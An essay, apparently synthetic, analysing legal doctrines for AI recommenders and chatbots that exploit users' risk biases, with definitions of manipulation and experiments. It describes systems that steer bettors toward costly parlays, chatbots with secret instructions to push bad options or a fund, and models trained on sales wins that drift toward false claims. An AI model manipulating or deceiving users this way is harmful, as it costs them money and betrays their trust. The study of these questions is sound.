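# Legal Doctrines for AI Systems That Exploit Users' Judgment Biases

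## Biases about probability and risk, and the AI systems that can act on them

A judgment bias is a systematic, predictable error in estimating a probability or weighing a risk. Sellers were profiting from such errors long before psychologists began documenting them half a century ago, and AI systems now do some of the selling. A recommender system selects and ranks what each user sees, such as the bets at the top of a betting app, and its developers usually train it on clicks, time spent or revenue. A conversational system, such as a chatbot or shopping assistant, advises or sells through dialogue. A company can use either kind of system to profit from a customer's error, even if everything the system tells the customer is true.

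In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar argued from ordinary economics that if people's errors are predictable, whoever controls the setting of a choice can exploit them, and the profit motive will push firms to do so "whether consciously or not". They were writing about manufacturers and their advertising, but their argument fits a system that rearranges each customer's screen according to what that customer did last better than it fits a 1990s advertisement.

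### The biases

Overweighting small probabilities means treating a remote chance as if it were a larger one. It may lead the same person to buy a lottery ticket and insure a cheap phone. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, suggested that this tendency contributes to the appeal of both gambling and insurance.

Base-rate neglect is the failure to consider how common something is. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, rather than the 95% that the false-alarm rate might suggest, because false alarms outnumber true positives by about 50 to one.

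Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People buy alarms after a burglary on their street, even though the town's burglary rate has hardly changed. Availability and base-rate neglect often occur together, since a vivid case is easier to think about than a rate.

Optimism about one's own risk is the belief that bad odds apply to other people. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, measured it among frequent sports bettors in the United States. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar wagered. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that the 444 participants remembered their past losses but thought the future would be different.

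The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens out in the short run. After a coin lands heads five times, an onlooker feels that tails is due, but the chance of tails is still one half.

Framing is the effect of wording on choice when the facts stay the same. A patient who hears that 90 of 100 people survive an operation may agree to it more readily than one who hears that 10 of 100 die.

### How much weight a 1% risk gets

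For the overweighting of small probabilities there is a formula. The standard theory of rational choice multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replaced the probability with a decision weight, the weight that a person's choice actually gives to the outcome. For a simple risk of loss with probability p, the weight is

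w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The parameter δ sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities, and the two are equal when δ = 1. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ from the choices of 25 graduate students, who repeatedly chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. The median estimate was 0.69.

For a 1% risk, the numerator is 0.01^0.69, or 0.0417. The denominator is the sum of 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69, or 0.9931, raised to the power 1/0.69. The sum is 1.0348, so the denominator is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so a 1% risk gets a weight of about 4%. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that small risks get more weight than their true probability and large risks get less.

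| True probability of the loss | Decision weight (δ = 0.69) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 77.5% |

The 4% figure in the first row is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for illustration. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Their own data at 1% vary. The median student treated a 1% risk of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, or 3.5% of the amount at stake, but a 1% risk of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, or 1.5%.

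*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found clear support, on average, for the general pattern of reduced sensitivity to changes in probability. It also found large differences between studies, most of which it could not explain. The pattern depends on people reading the odds, and many studies in which participants had to discover the odds by sampling report the opposite curve. Some researchers whose work the meta-analysis discusses doubt that the pattern is about risk at all, because the same behaviour appears in equally complicated tasks that involve no risk.

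Studies of real purchases have found similar results. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and O'Donoghue (2012) found that households substantially overweighted small probabilities when choosing insurance deductibles. The most relevant evidence here comes from *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, in which Abito and Salant (2018) studied extended warranties at a large American electronics retailer. Their model indicates that television buyers acted as if a 5% chance of failure were 13%, close to the 11% in the table.

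A buyer may overpay for cover because they know the risk is 5% but give it too much weight, or because they don't know the risk and guess too high. In experiments, Abito and Salant found that guessing too high explained most of the overpayment. Participants who had not been told the failure rate estimated it at about 14%, and those who had been told were willing to pay about half as much for cover. The formula describes only buyers who give too much weight to a known risk, but a seller can profit from either mistake.

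### How a system comes to act on a bias

A recommender system can exploit a bias without anyone programming it to do so. For example, a betting app's recommender might choose what to put at the top of the screen using a record of the customer's recent behaviour, a list of possible offers, and data on how much each kind of offer has earned from customers with similar records. It estimates the revenue from each offer and shows the ones with the highest estimates. Occasionally it shows something else, which produces data on offers it has rarely made. It adds each response to the data, which changes the next estimate.

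Suppose that customers whose last bet failed by a single result accept long-shot bets more often than other customers do. The estimated revenue from offering long shots at that moment goes up, and the app starts to show more of them then. This requires only a correlation between a pattern of behaviour and revenue, so it can happen without an engineer programming in "near miss" or the model having any concept of a bias.

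The same loop can continue after the decision that started it is reversed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a platform that temporarily boosts one type of video. Users' responses to the boost can enter the training data and alter what the system recommends after the boost ends. The loop can also occur when the system's target is something other than money. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that people pay more attention to negative information than to positive, and believe it more readily. A feed that its developers train on attention can therefore drift towards alarming material even if nobody intended it to.

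Commercial betting recommenders already learn this way. *BETBY* (Emelyanov, 2025) describes one that learns from players' behaviour and, in its newest version, adjusts as they place each bet. Emelyanov heads AI at the company that sells it, and the figures are the company's own. Customers who saw personalised offers placed 21% more bets on average than customers who saw offers picked by staff, and operators' margins also rose. Combined bets, which pay only if several results all come in, made up 83% of bets placed directly from the top of the screen with personalisation and 78% without.

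Emelyanov's explanation is relevance, meaning that the system brings together matches that a player wants to combine. That may well be right, but a system that learns from revenue alone cannot distinguish a customer who enjoys combined bets from one who misjudges their odds, because both produce the same entry in the revenue data.

In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill says that what a customer will pay depends on income, on how much the customer values the product, and on the customer's misperceptions. If an algorithm tries to set each price just below the most that customer will pay, the price will reflect all three factors. Bar-Gill adds that when the algorithm is a "black box", the seller may not know how it arrives at a price.

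A conversational system can also use what customers tell it. A large language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far and any instructions from the business that deploys it. If a shopper mentions that a laptop is for a daughter leaving for university, the next reply can describe a screen that failed in exam week. If the shopper then says that $36 a year for cover sounds like a lot, the system can call it ten cents a day. Both replies may be true. Unlike a printed advertisement, which uses one framing for everybody, a chatbot can drop a framing that has failed and try another within a minute.

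An AI system can also probe for users' biases. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) cites work in which a researcher used chatbots to assess people's susceptibility to framing and their loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an audit of AI agents that covertly argued with people, starts from the concern that fluent, emotionally charged arguments appeal to quick, intuitive thinking, in which a vivid case overrides a base rate. Experiments can test how much such tactics change behaviour.

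In sales data, Abito and Salant found strong demand for warranties in shops and weak demand online. They suggest that a salesperson who reminds a buyer that televisions break may trigger an overreaction, and that this is harder to do on a web page. A sales chatbot could give online buyers similar reminders.

Language models, like recommenders, can learn a tactic in training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write competing sales pitches for real products. A language model playing the buyers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. The share of pitches that misdescribed the product rose, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The share was small, rising from 2.3% to 2.6% for one model. Human participants preferred that model's pitches to those of the untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

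Those were false statements, which the law has long dealt with. But the training rewarded any pitch that won the sale, whether it used a lie or a true but frightening anecdote. A check for factual accuracy would not catch the anecdote.

### Three cases

In the first case, a shop's warranty chatbot offers cover to a customer buying an appliance. The cover insures against a breakdown that would cost $500 and has a 1% chance of happening, so it is worth $5 on average. The chatbot describes breakdowns vividly but truthfully. If the customer weighs the 1% risk as if it were 4%, the cover seems worth about $20, and a price of $18 looks like a bargain. A customer who buys it at that price pays $13 more than the average payout.

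The $20 figure is based on linear value, where a $500 loss feels exactly 100 times as bad as a $5 loss. Tversky and Kahneman found that large losses feel somewhat less bad than that. With their median estimate, the customer would pay only about $13 and would turn the offer down, unless the chatbot's stories pushed the weight above 4%. The price in the example is still plausible, because the television buyers in Abito and Salant's data paid $90 or more to cover a 7% risk of losing at most $400, and that coverage is worth at most $28 on average.

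It is less certain that such a customer has made a mistake. *How do people value extended warranties?* reports two field surveys in which consumers greatly overestimated both the likelihood and the cost of a breakdown. Yet the best predictor of a purchase was the emotional benefit that people expected from being covered. If the customer is knowingly buying peace of mind, $13 may be a fair price for it. That defence looks much weaker if the chatbot created the anxiety that the warranty relieves.

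The second case is a betting app whose recommender has learned to offer five-leg parlays to customers who have just had a near miss. A parlay is a combined bet that pays only if every leg, or individual result, comes in. Each leg has a 50% chance and pays $1.91 per dollar staked, including the stake. A single bet returns 95.5 cents per dollar on average, a loss of 4.5 cents. In the parlay, the operator's cut applies five times, so the average return is 0.955 to the fifth power, or 79.4 cents per dollar, a loss of about 21 cents.

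What the bettor sees is a chance to turn $1 into $25.42. The chance is one in 32, and fair odds would pay $32. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains has the same form, with a parameter of 0.61, and it gives this 3.1% chance a weight of about 10%. On linear values, the $1 ticket then seems worth about $2.60, while a $1 single bet seems worth only 80 cents. The same person could sensibly refuse the cheaper bet and accept the one that costs over four times as much. (This again stretches the formula below 5%.)

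These margins are realistic. Legal Sports Report, a trade publication, estimates that American sportsbooks keep around 20% of the money staked on parlays and around 5% of the money staked on single bets. In New Jersey, parlays made up 32% of stakes and 65% of revenue over 12 months. The Stanford brief found that the people who bet most heavily on parlays were the most overoptimistic.

The near miss is the less well-supported part of the example. Near misses are common, since a five-leg bet wins exactly four legs five times as often as it wins all five. *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, an interview study, suggests that they may motivate further gambling. Experiments give that view less support. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, found a stronger urge to gamble after a near miss but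 no effect on further gambling, and the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* reports a failure to replicate the effect on slot machines. The example depends on enough of this app's customers responding to near misses. If they did not, the recommender would have had nothing to learn, but the 21 cents would be the same.

In the third case, a saver asks an investment assistant where to put some money. The firm behind the assistant earns more when savers choose a riskier fund, so the assistant stresses that fund's recent gains to move them there. This is steering, which means designing or instructing a system to move users towards an option for a reason other than their own request. The gains are real, but because they come easily to mind, the saver may treat them as a better guide to the future than they are and give too little thought to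 how often such funds fall. The loss is also harder to measure than in the other examples, because the riskier fund may do well and may even have been the better choice for a young saver with decades to wait.

The legal question is whether existing law applies to a firm that profits from a customer's predictable error about risk when its system has produced no false statements. If it does, a second question is whether it matters if someone designed the system to exploit the error, as with the investment assistant, or if the system learned to exploit it in training, as with the betting app.

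## What counts as exploiting a bias

The warranty chatbot, the betting app and the investment assistant all earn money when a customer misjudges a risk. Honest insurers and state lotteries do too, and few people would call all of these manipulators. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several definitions of manipulation that would separate the manipulators from the rest, but they classify the three cases differently.

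### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a shop wants more customers to buy its $18 cover. Its chatbot could use rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to assess, and state the price, the repair cost and the 1% risk. The shop could instead use coercion, which works by force or threats, and refuse to hand over an appliance that a customer has already paid for until the customer buys cover. The legal scholar Sunstein observes in *Manipulation* that coercion is usually blunt and open, and nobody is fooled.

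Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. Liars do this by asserting something they don't believe, but true statements can also deceive. Sunstein's example is an airline ticket that costs "just $199" until the buyer discovers fees that bring the total to $299. A company therefore can't rule out deception by proving that every sentence is true. Cases are harder when the customer ends up with no false belief, or with one that the seller did not cause.

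A nudge is a subtle influence, without force or threats, meant to help people choose better, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Some nudges work through biases. Defenders of nudges point out that there is often no neutral arrangement, since a surgeon must give either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door as it closes. Likewise, some fact about the warranty has to come first, but that does not justify choosing the order that most inflates the risk in customers' minds.

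Writers define the scope of manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation. Sunstein separates manipulation from lying and deception because it can happen without either. Both approaches fit a rough description of manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or degrading a person's reasoning, but the writers disagree about what "bypassing or degrading" means.

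### Five definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account like any other fact, so the decision remains their own. Under this definition, the manipulator must also intend the influence to be hidden.

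Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's "capacity for reflection and deliberation", which makes manipulation a matter of degree. The word "sufficiently" excludes influences that nobody objects to, such as a friend's cheerful tone of voice, even though they don't engage reflection either. It also leaves the threshold open, as Sunstein accepts. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) instead refers to influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective choice. This wording drops "sufficiently" but still doesn't specify how much respect is enough.

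Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs should be true and that people should attend to them only when they are relevant. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals. Later writers describe this as inducing a faulty mental state. A manipulator can do this without saying anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack reminds her of the danger while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. The danger may be real, but it is irrelevant to the holidays, and Jack raises it because an anxious Jill is easier to bully.

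The legal scholar Eric Posner gives an account closer to commerce, in which a manipulator profits from another person's mistaken assumptions without stating a falsehood. This fits the television buyers who guess that 14% of sets break when only 5% do. It fits less well when a customer knows that the risk is 1% but weighs it as if it were 4%, because that customer has made no mistaken assumption.

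Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities*, define manipulation as "prioritizing disclosed information in a way that conflicts with" its recipients' interests. In their account, the seller tells the truth but makes some facts easier to find than others, for instance by printing "whole grain" on the front of a packet that also contains white flour. Buyers who have time to check only some features will check the ones that are easiest to find.

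This definition can apply even when buyers reason perfectly and know what the seller is doing. Suppose a warranty is worth $20 if it covers the likely faults and the insurer pays claims promptly, and nothing if either feature is missing. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. The warranty costs $5, and a buyer has time to check only one feature. Sellers always point to a feature that is present if there is one. A rational buyer knows this and works out that only one in three warranties with at least one feature has both. Such a warranty is worth $6.67 on average, so the buyer pays $5 and regrets it two times in three. If sellers had to point to a missing feature whenever there was one, buyers would buy only the warranties with both features, and the average gain per shopper would rise from $1.25 to $3.75.

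If the product had only one feature, a seller could not manipulate a rational buyer by ordering the facts, because the buyer would take silence as bad news. When the product has several features, the buyer can infer less from silence about one of them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that less rational buyers give too little weight to what they have not seen, which makes the harm worse. A seller can therefore manipulate buyers by ordering the facts with or without exploiting a bias.

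### Four hard examples

The definitions lead to different results in the four hard cases in the table's columns. In the first, the warranty chatbot starts by describing a flooded kitchen and gives the 1% figure last. In the second, adapted from an example of Sunstein's, a free health app truthfully warns users that skipping exercise will triple their risk of a fatal illness. The risk rises only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, but exercise is still good for them. In the third, the investment assistant praises a saver's eye for funds. The saver knows that it praises everybody but warms to it anyway and buys. The fourth is the betting app, supposing that nobody at the company intended it to pursue customers after a near miss.

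| Definition | Vivid order | Better choice | Open flattery | No intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if customers could not easily notice the tactic | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Borderline | Yes, mildly | Yes, if it displaces deliberation | No |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Yes, if the fear outruns the risk | Yes | Yes, if desire outruns judgment | No |
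| Mistaken assumptions (Posner) | Only if the customer has the risk wrong | No, if nobody profits | No | Yes |
| Misplaced priorities (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar) | Yes, if it crowds out more useful facts | No, if the user gains | No | Possibly |

Some of these verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and their authors might disagree with them. Sunstein explicitly addresses the vivid order, though, listing a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages as a borderline case. Under the hidden-influence definition, the verdict depends largely on what has to be hidden. Customers know that a shop's chatbot is there to sell, but they probably don't know that it opened with the flood because an earlier, calmer pitch had failed with them.

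Noggle's definition also raises the question of who decides that a fear is excessive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, hold that manipulators must themselves regard the mental state they induce as faulty, while others apply an objective standard. Under the subjective standard, a salesperson who sincerely dreads breakdowns does not manipulate anyone by spreading that dread. A chatbot probably does not regard anything as faulty, so under this standard attention shifts to whoever wrote its instructions.

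People who define manipulation as harmful would judge the health app differently from those who don't. The philosopher Anne Barnhill limits manipulation to influence that typically or probably works against the person's self-interest. Sunstein rejects that limit because a salesperson can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer goes on to enjoy. He considers citing the tripled risk mildly manipulative, but thinks it might be justified if it saved many lives. It seems right to separate whether the app manipulates its users from whether it harms them, since otherwise nobody could know whether it had manipulated them until their health outcomes were known.

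Open flattery is the most awkward case for the hidden-influence definition. Its defenders can say that a person who sees the temptation and gives in has still made the decision, though for a bad reason. But most people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though all three are hard to miss. Noggle's examples include Satan openly tempting the fasting Christ. In a later version of the theory, Noggle argues that open pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, and that acting this way is also a mistake. A flattered saver who thinks "I shouldn't" and buys the fund fits that description.

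### Manipulation without a manipulator

The betting app is a hard case for a different reason, which is intent. Sunstein insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, because otherwise cold weather would manipulate people into staying indoors. Yet the first test case in his later book is a social media feed whose AI learns what each user will click on. The platform intends to keep users engaged, but no one may have chosen the specific methods the AI uses.

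The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar algorithm, which tries out variations of a screen and keeps whichever increases some behaviour, and sets out several answers to whether it manipulates people. Manipulation might require no intention, but then the weather could again count as manipulative. It might require a full intention, in which case the same screen is manipulative when a designer chooses it but not when a program does. Some philosophers compromise and say that technology manipulates in a looser sense. Others focus on carelessness. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something and be reckless about how.

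A carelessness standard suits the betting app better than the alternatives. The operator wants customers to bet more, and it lets a program choose how to achieve this without regard to whether the methods give customers any reason to bet. A strict intent requirement would also reward a company for not looking at what its system had learned. The carelessness standard is harder to apply to effects that nobody could have foreseen. It seems harsh to call an operator reckless on the day the recommender first finds the near-miss pattern, but much less so after the pattern has been in the company's own revenue data for a year.

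### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is having one's reasoning subverted, and in their view all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what a person believes or does in a way that goes against that person's interests.

The warranty customer who overpays suffers outcome harm, and so does the bettor who moves from single bets to costlier parlays. The saver may suffer only process harm. If the riskier fund does well, the saver ends up richer, even though the assistant emphasized recent gains because doing so made the firm money. The distinction matters legally because a rule that requires significant harm, such as Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, does not cover most process harm.

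Philosophers have long had separate Kantian and welfarist objections to manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives the Kantian objection that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and the welfarist objection that it replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money but regard the damage to autonomy as the deeper harm.

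Process harm is the more disputed of the two. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that a manipulator usually leaves people to make their own choice, so manipulation has less to do with autonomy than most writers suppose. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, a statute should name that right instead of banning manipulation as such. Sunstein's preferred comparison in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) fits Gibert's view in commercial cases. He describes some manipulators as thieves, and theft infringes a right that the law already protects.

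### Does exploiting a bias wrong the user?

The case for saying that it does can be set out in four premises.

1. The user makes a predictable error about a risk.
2. The company behind the system profits from the error.
3. The user would object if informed.
4. The influence does not pass through the user's reasons.

If all four hold, the company has taken something from the user that the user did not knowingly give. Each has a serious objection.

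An article in Nautilus points out that behavioural researchers can speak of "systematic errors" only if economic models of rationality define the right answer, and suggests that departing from those models may often produce the best outcome. A customer who pays $18 for peace of mind, for example, may not have made an error. This is a good objection to treating every unusual decision weight as a mistake, but it doesn't apply to a customer who overestimates how often televisions break, because that is a mistake under any theory of rationality.

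A company accused of exploiting a bias can answer that it profits from what people want. Revenue data cannot settle whether this is true, but an experiment can help. If the company clearly shows the true odds to a random group of customers and their demand falls, the drop roughly measures how much it was earning from wrong guesses. Abito and Salant's warranty experiments found such a drop.

Whether users would object to a tactic depends on what they are told about it. A bettor who learns that parlays lose 21 cents per dollar may still place the bet, but may be angry to learn that the app waits for a near miss before offering one. Buss argues that people do not reject all manipulation, and cites courtship, which often involves a good deal of it. Sunstein adds that manipulation can even be fun, within limits. The premise that users would object is therefore strongest when the tactic targets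 a user at a weak moment, and a company could test it by describing the tactic to users and asking them.

The claim about reasons is the most open to objection. Appliances do break, and a story about a flooded kitchen reminds the customer of a real reason to buy cover. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation in general works through people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it. Some emotional appeals are also legitimate, such as graphic warnings about texting while driving. Moti Gorin's account of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons suggests a better version of the claim. If the chatbot would tell the same story whether the risk was 1% or 20%, its use of the story does not depend on how good the customer's reasons are, even though the story supplies one. A system that learns from revenue alone will usually fail to track reasons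 in this way, but without the deliberateness that Gorin requires.

Even with these repairs, the argument may also condemn ordinary advertising. Advertisers have always profited from predictable reactions, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Robert Arrington replied that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics overestimate its power. Sunstein describes a car advertisement in which an attractive couple step out on their way to a glamorous party. It hardly appeals to deliberation, but everybody knows the company is trying to sell cars, and convention allows it. Sunstein thinks the burdens of regulating manipulation in general would far outweigh the benefits. On his view, the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the attempt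 succeeds in getting past people's deliberation. Since nearly every advertiser is self-interested, the strength of the objection to an advertisement depends mostly on whether it succeeds.

An argument limited to errors about risk covers fewer advertisements. The car advertisement gives viewers no probability to get wrong, so the first premise doesn't apply to it or to most advertising that sells an image. The premise does apply to a lottery poster showing a winner's yacht. The main differences between the poster and the betting app are that the poster shows everyone the same yacht and can't be timed to reach a particular person just after a loss. Those are differences of degree, and a legislature would have to decide how much tailoring to allow. Sunstein sees a serious risk that a general legal right against manipulation would be vague and overbroad, and he would begin by prohibiting the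 most egregious practices.

### Intent, technique or effect

A legislature that wants a definition also has to choose what the definition depends on. A definition based on intent would cover the investment assistant, because the firm meant to move savers towards the fund that pays it more. It would not cover sellers whose customers merely happen to err, or the betting operator, as long as the operator trains its recommender on revenue and doesn't look into how the recommender raises it. Intent is also difficult to prove.

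A definition based on technique covers certain methods regardless of intent, and a regulator can look for them in a system before any customer loses money. But most of these methods also have innocent uses. Vivid examples can help sell a warranty, and they can also persuade people to put their phones away while driving. A narrow rule, such as a ban on offering parlay bets in the hour after a bettor narrowly loses, avoids restricting innocent uses. But a recommender that learns from revenue may soon find another time when the offers work as well.

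The effect test is the only one of the three that covers the betting app without a rule written for it. But someone has to estimate what customers would have chosen otherwise, which is expensive and open to dispute. The test also excuses manipulation that fails, or that happens to leave its target better off, as it might the saver. Used alone, it would penalise a seller who only stocked a product that people misjudge.

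The three can be combined, and for systems that learn, the most promising combination is probably effect and carelessness. A company would then be liable for predictable losses that it could have found in its own data, even if it never looked.

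## Experiments on whether AI systems change people's choices

Holding companies liable for predictable losses makes sense only if AI systems cause such losses. Experiments so far give strong evidence that these systems persuade people, but weaker evidence that they manipulate people or cause them financial harm. An experiment can show persuasion by finding that people choose differently after dealing with a system. To show manipulation, it must also establish how the system changed their minds. Financial harm needs separate evidence, because people can end up with a good or bad deal whether they were manipulated or honestly persuaded.

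### A program that learned when to pay

The proof of concept, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), predates ChatGPT. Participants chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant no win. Before each choice, a program secretly set which squares would pay, and it could not change this afterwards. It was designed to make people choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It could not assign more wins to the target than to the other square, because each had to have exactly 25 wins over 100 turns.

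The researchers trained a small neural network, with no more than ten cells, on the records of 484 people who had played without an adversary. It learned to predict a player's next choice from that player's earlier choices and wins, so it could serve as a simulated player. The researchers then had a second network, the adversary, play against the simulated player many thousands of times, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. The adversary received a reward whenever the simulated player picked the target, and it gradually learned where to place the wins.

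When the adversary interacted with real people, the first network tracked each person's choices as they made them, so the adversary always had an estimate of what that person would do next.

Simulated games show how the adversary used the estimate. In one, it opened with a run of wins on the target. Once the player settled there, it placed wins on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it and would probably miss them. It also began to award wins on the target only some of the time, which saved wins for later and hardly affected the player's choices. If the player switched squares, it briefly awarded wins on the target more often. Another simulated player tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing. The adversary learned to place a win on the other square just after each failed attempt, when the player had already left.

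The 157 people who played against the adversary chose its target on 70% of turns. The two options had equal numbers of wins, so one might have expected 50%. The adversary's success depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated human player to choose the target on only 58% of turns.

The experiment is good evidence that the adversary steered players' choices, but poor evidence that it harmed them. A player would have won 25 cents by always choosing the left square or by always choosing the right one, so favouring the target square did not in itself lose the player money. Dezfouli and colleagues also left it to future research to identify which known biases the adversary was exploiting.

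Another of their experiments did involve taking people's money. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give some to the program. The researchers tripled that amount, and the program chose how much to give back. One version, trained to earn as much as it could, gave back large shares at first to build trust, then cut them sharply and gave back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that gave back random shares. The researchers used the same technique to train another version, changing only its target, which was to make the two sides' earnings equal. This version narrowed the gap between them.

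The betting app's recommender also uses records of earlier customers to decide when to show an offer. In the game with the squares, every face that players saw was accurate and both squares carried 25 wins, so someone who checked the program only for false statements would have found none. But the game is very different from a sportsbook. Players had only the faces to guide them, while a bettor can look up the odds.

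### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether talking to a chatbot could steer people's decisions. They gave each of 233 participants three hypothetical decisions. About half chose products to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and the others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. For purchases, the bad options were a product over the budget, a cheap product that did not exist, and a product with a low initial price but a subscription that cost more in the end. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

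The chatbots all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and came in three versions. The first had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of pushing a particular bad option. It earned 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 if the user chose a different bad option, and none if the user chose the good one. The third had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of psychological tactics such as guilt trips and false urgency.

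For purchases, 61% of decisions shifted for the worse with the hidden-goal chatbot, compared with 28% with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36% for purchases, but its detailed results agree on the lower figures.)

The 61% overstates how often people gave up a good choice, because a shift for the worse includes a move from one bad option to another. The ratings are easier to interpret. The average rating of the good purchase fell from 6.4 to 5.8 among participants who talked to the hidden-goal chatbot and rose from 6.2 to 7.2 among those who talked to the neutral one. The main tests also treat each person's three decisions as if they came from three people, but the effect is still large in a model that accounts for this.

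The bigger limitation is that participants chose for an imaginary shopper with an imaginary budget, so the experiment shows persuasion towards harmful options but no actual financial harm. It also doesn't isolate truthful influence, because the chatbot with the list of tactics fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies in conversations about purchases. That share is small, but one invented expert opinion might be enough to decide a purchase.

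The experiment closest to the investment assistant comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies on finance, health and public policy with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The 3,309 people in the finance studies believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two funds. One held large, established companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other held young technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more.

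About a third of the participants then read a set of cards with analysts' opinions, which the researchers had selected to favour one fund. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with secret instructions to promote one of the funds. The instructions also included using manipulative tactics for half of these participants, and not deceiving them or inventing misinformation for the other half. Everyone then divided the money again. Finally, participants could ask to discuss their plan with a professional adviser, and could either keep a small bonus or invest it in their plan.

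The table gives the share of participants with each outcome. The odds ratios, in brackets, compare each chatbot with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with hidden goal | Chatbot with hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund after favouring the other | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Moved much further towards the promoted fund after favouring it or being neutral | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
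| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Among the people who read the cards and had favoured the other fund, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds of switching were 0.54. With the chatbot that used tactics, 327 switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 4.51. An odds ratio can make a change seem larger than it is. The share of people who switched was 35% with the cards and 65% with the chatbot, which is slightly less than double. Only the results for seeing an adviser are compatible with no effect.

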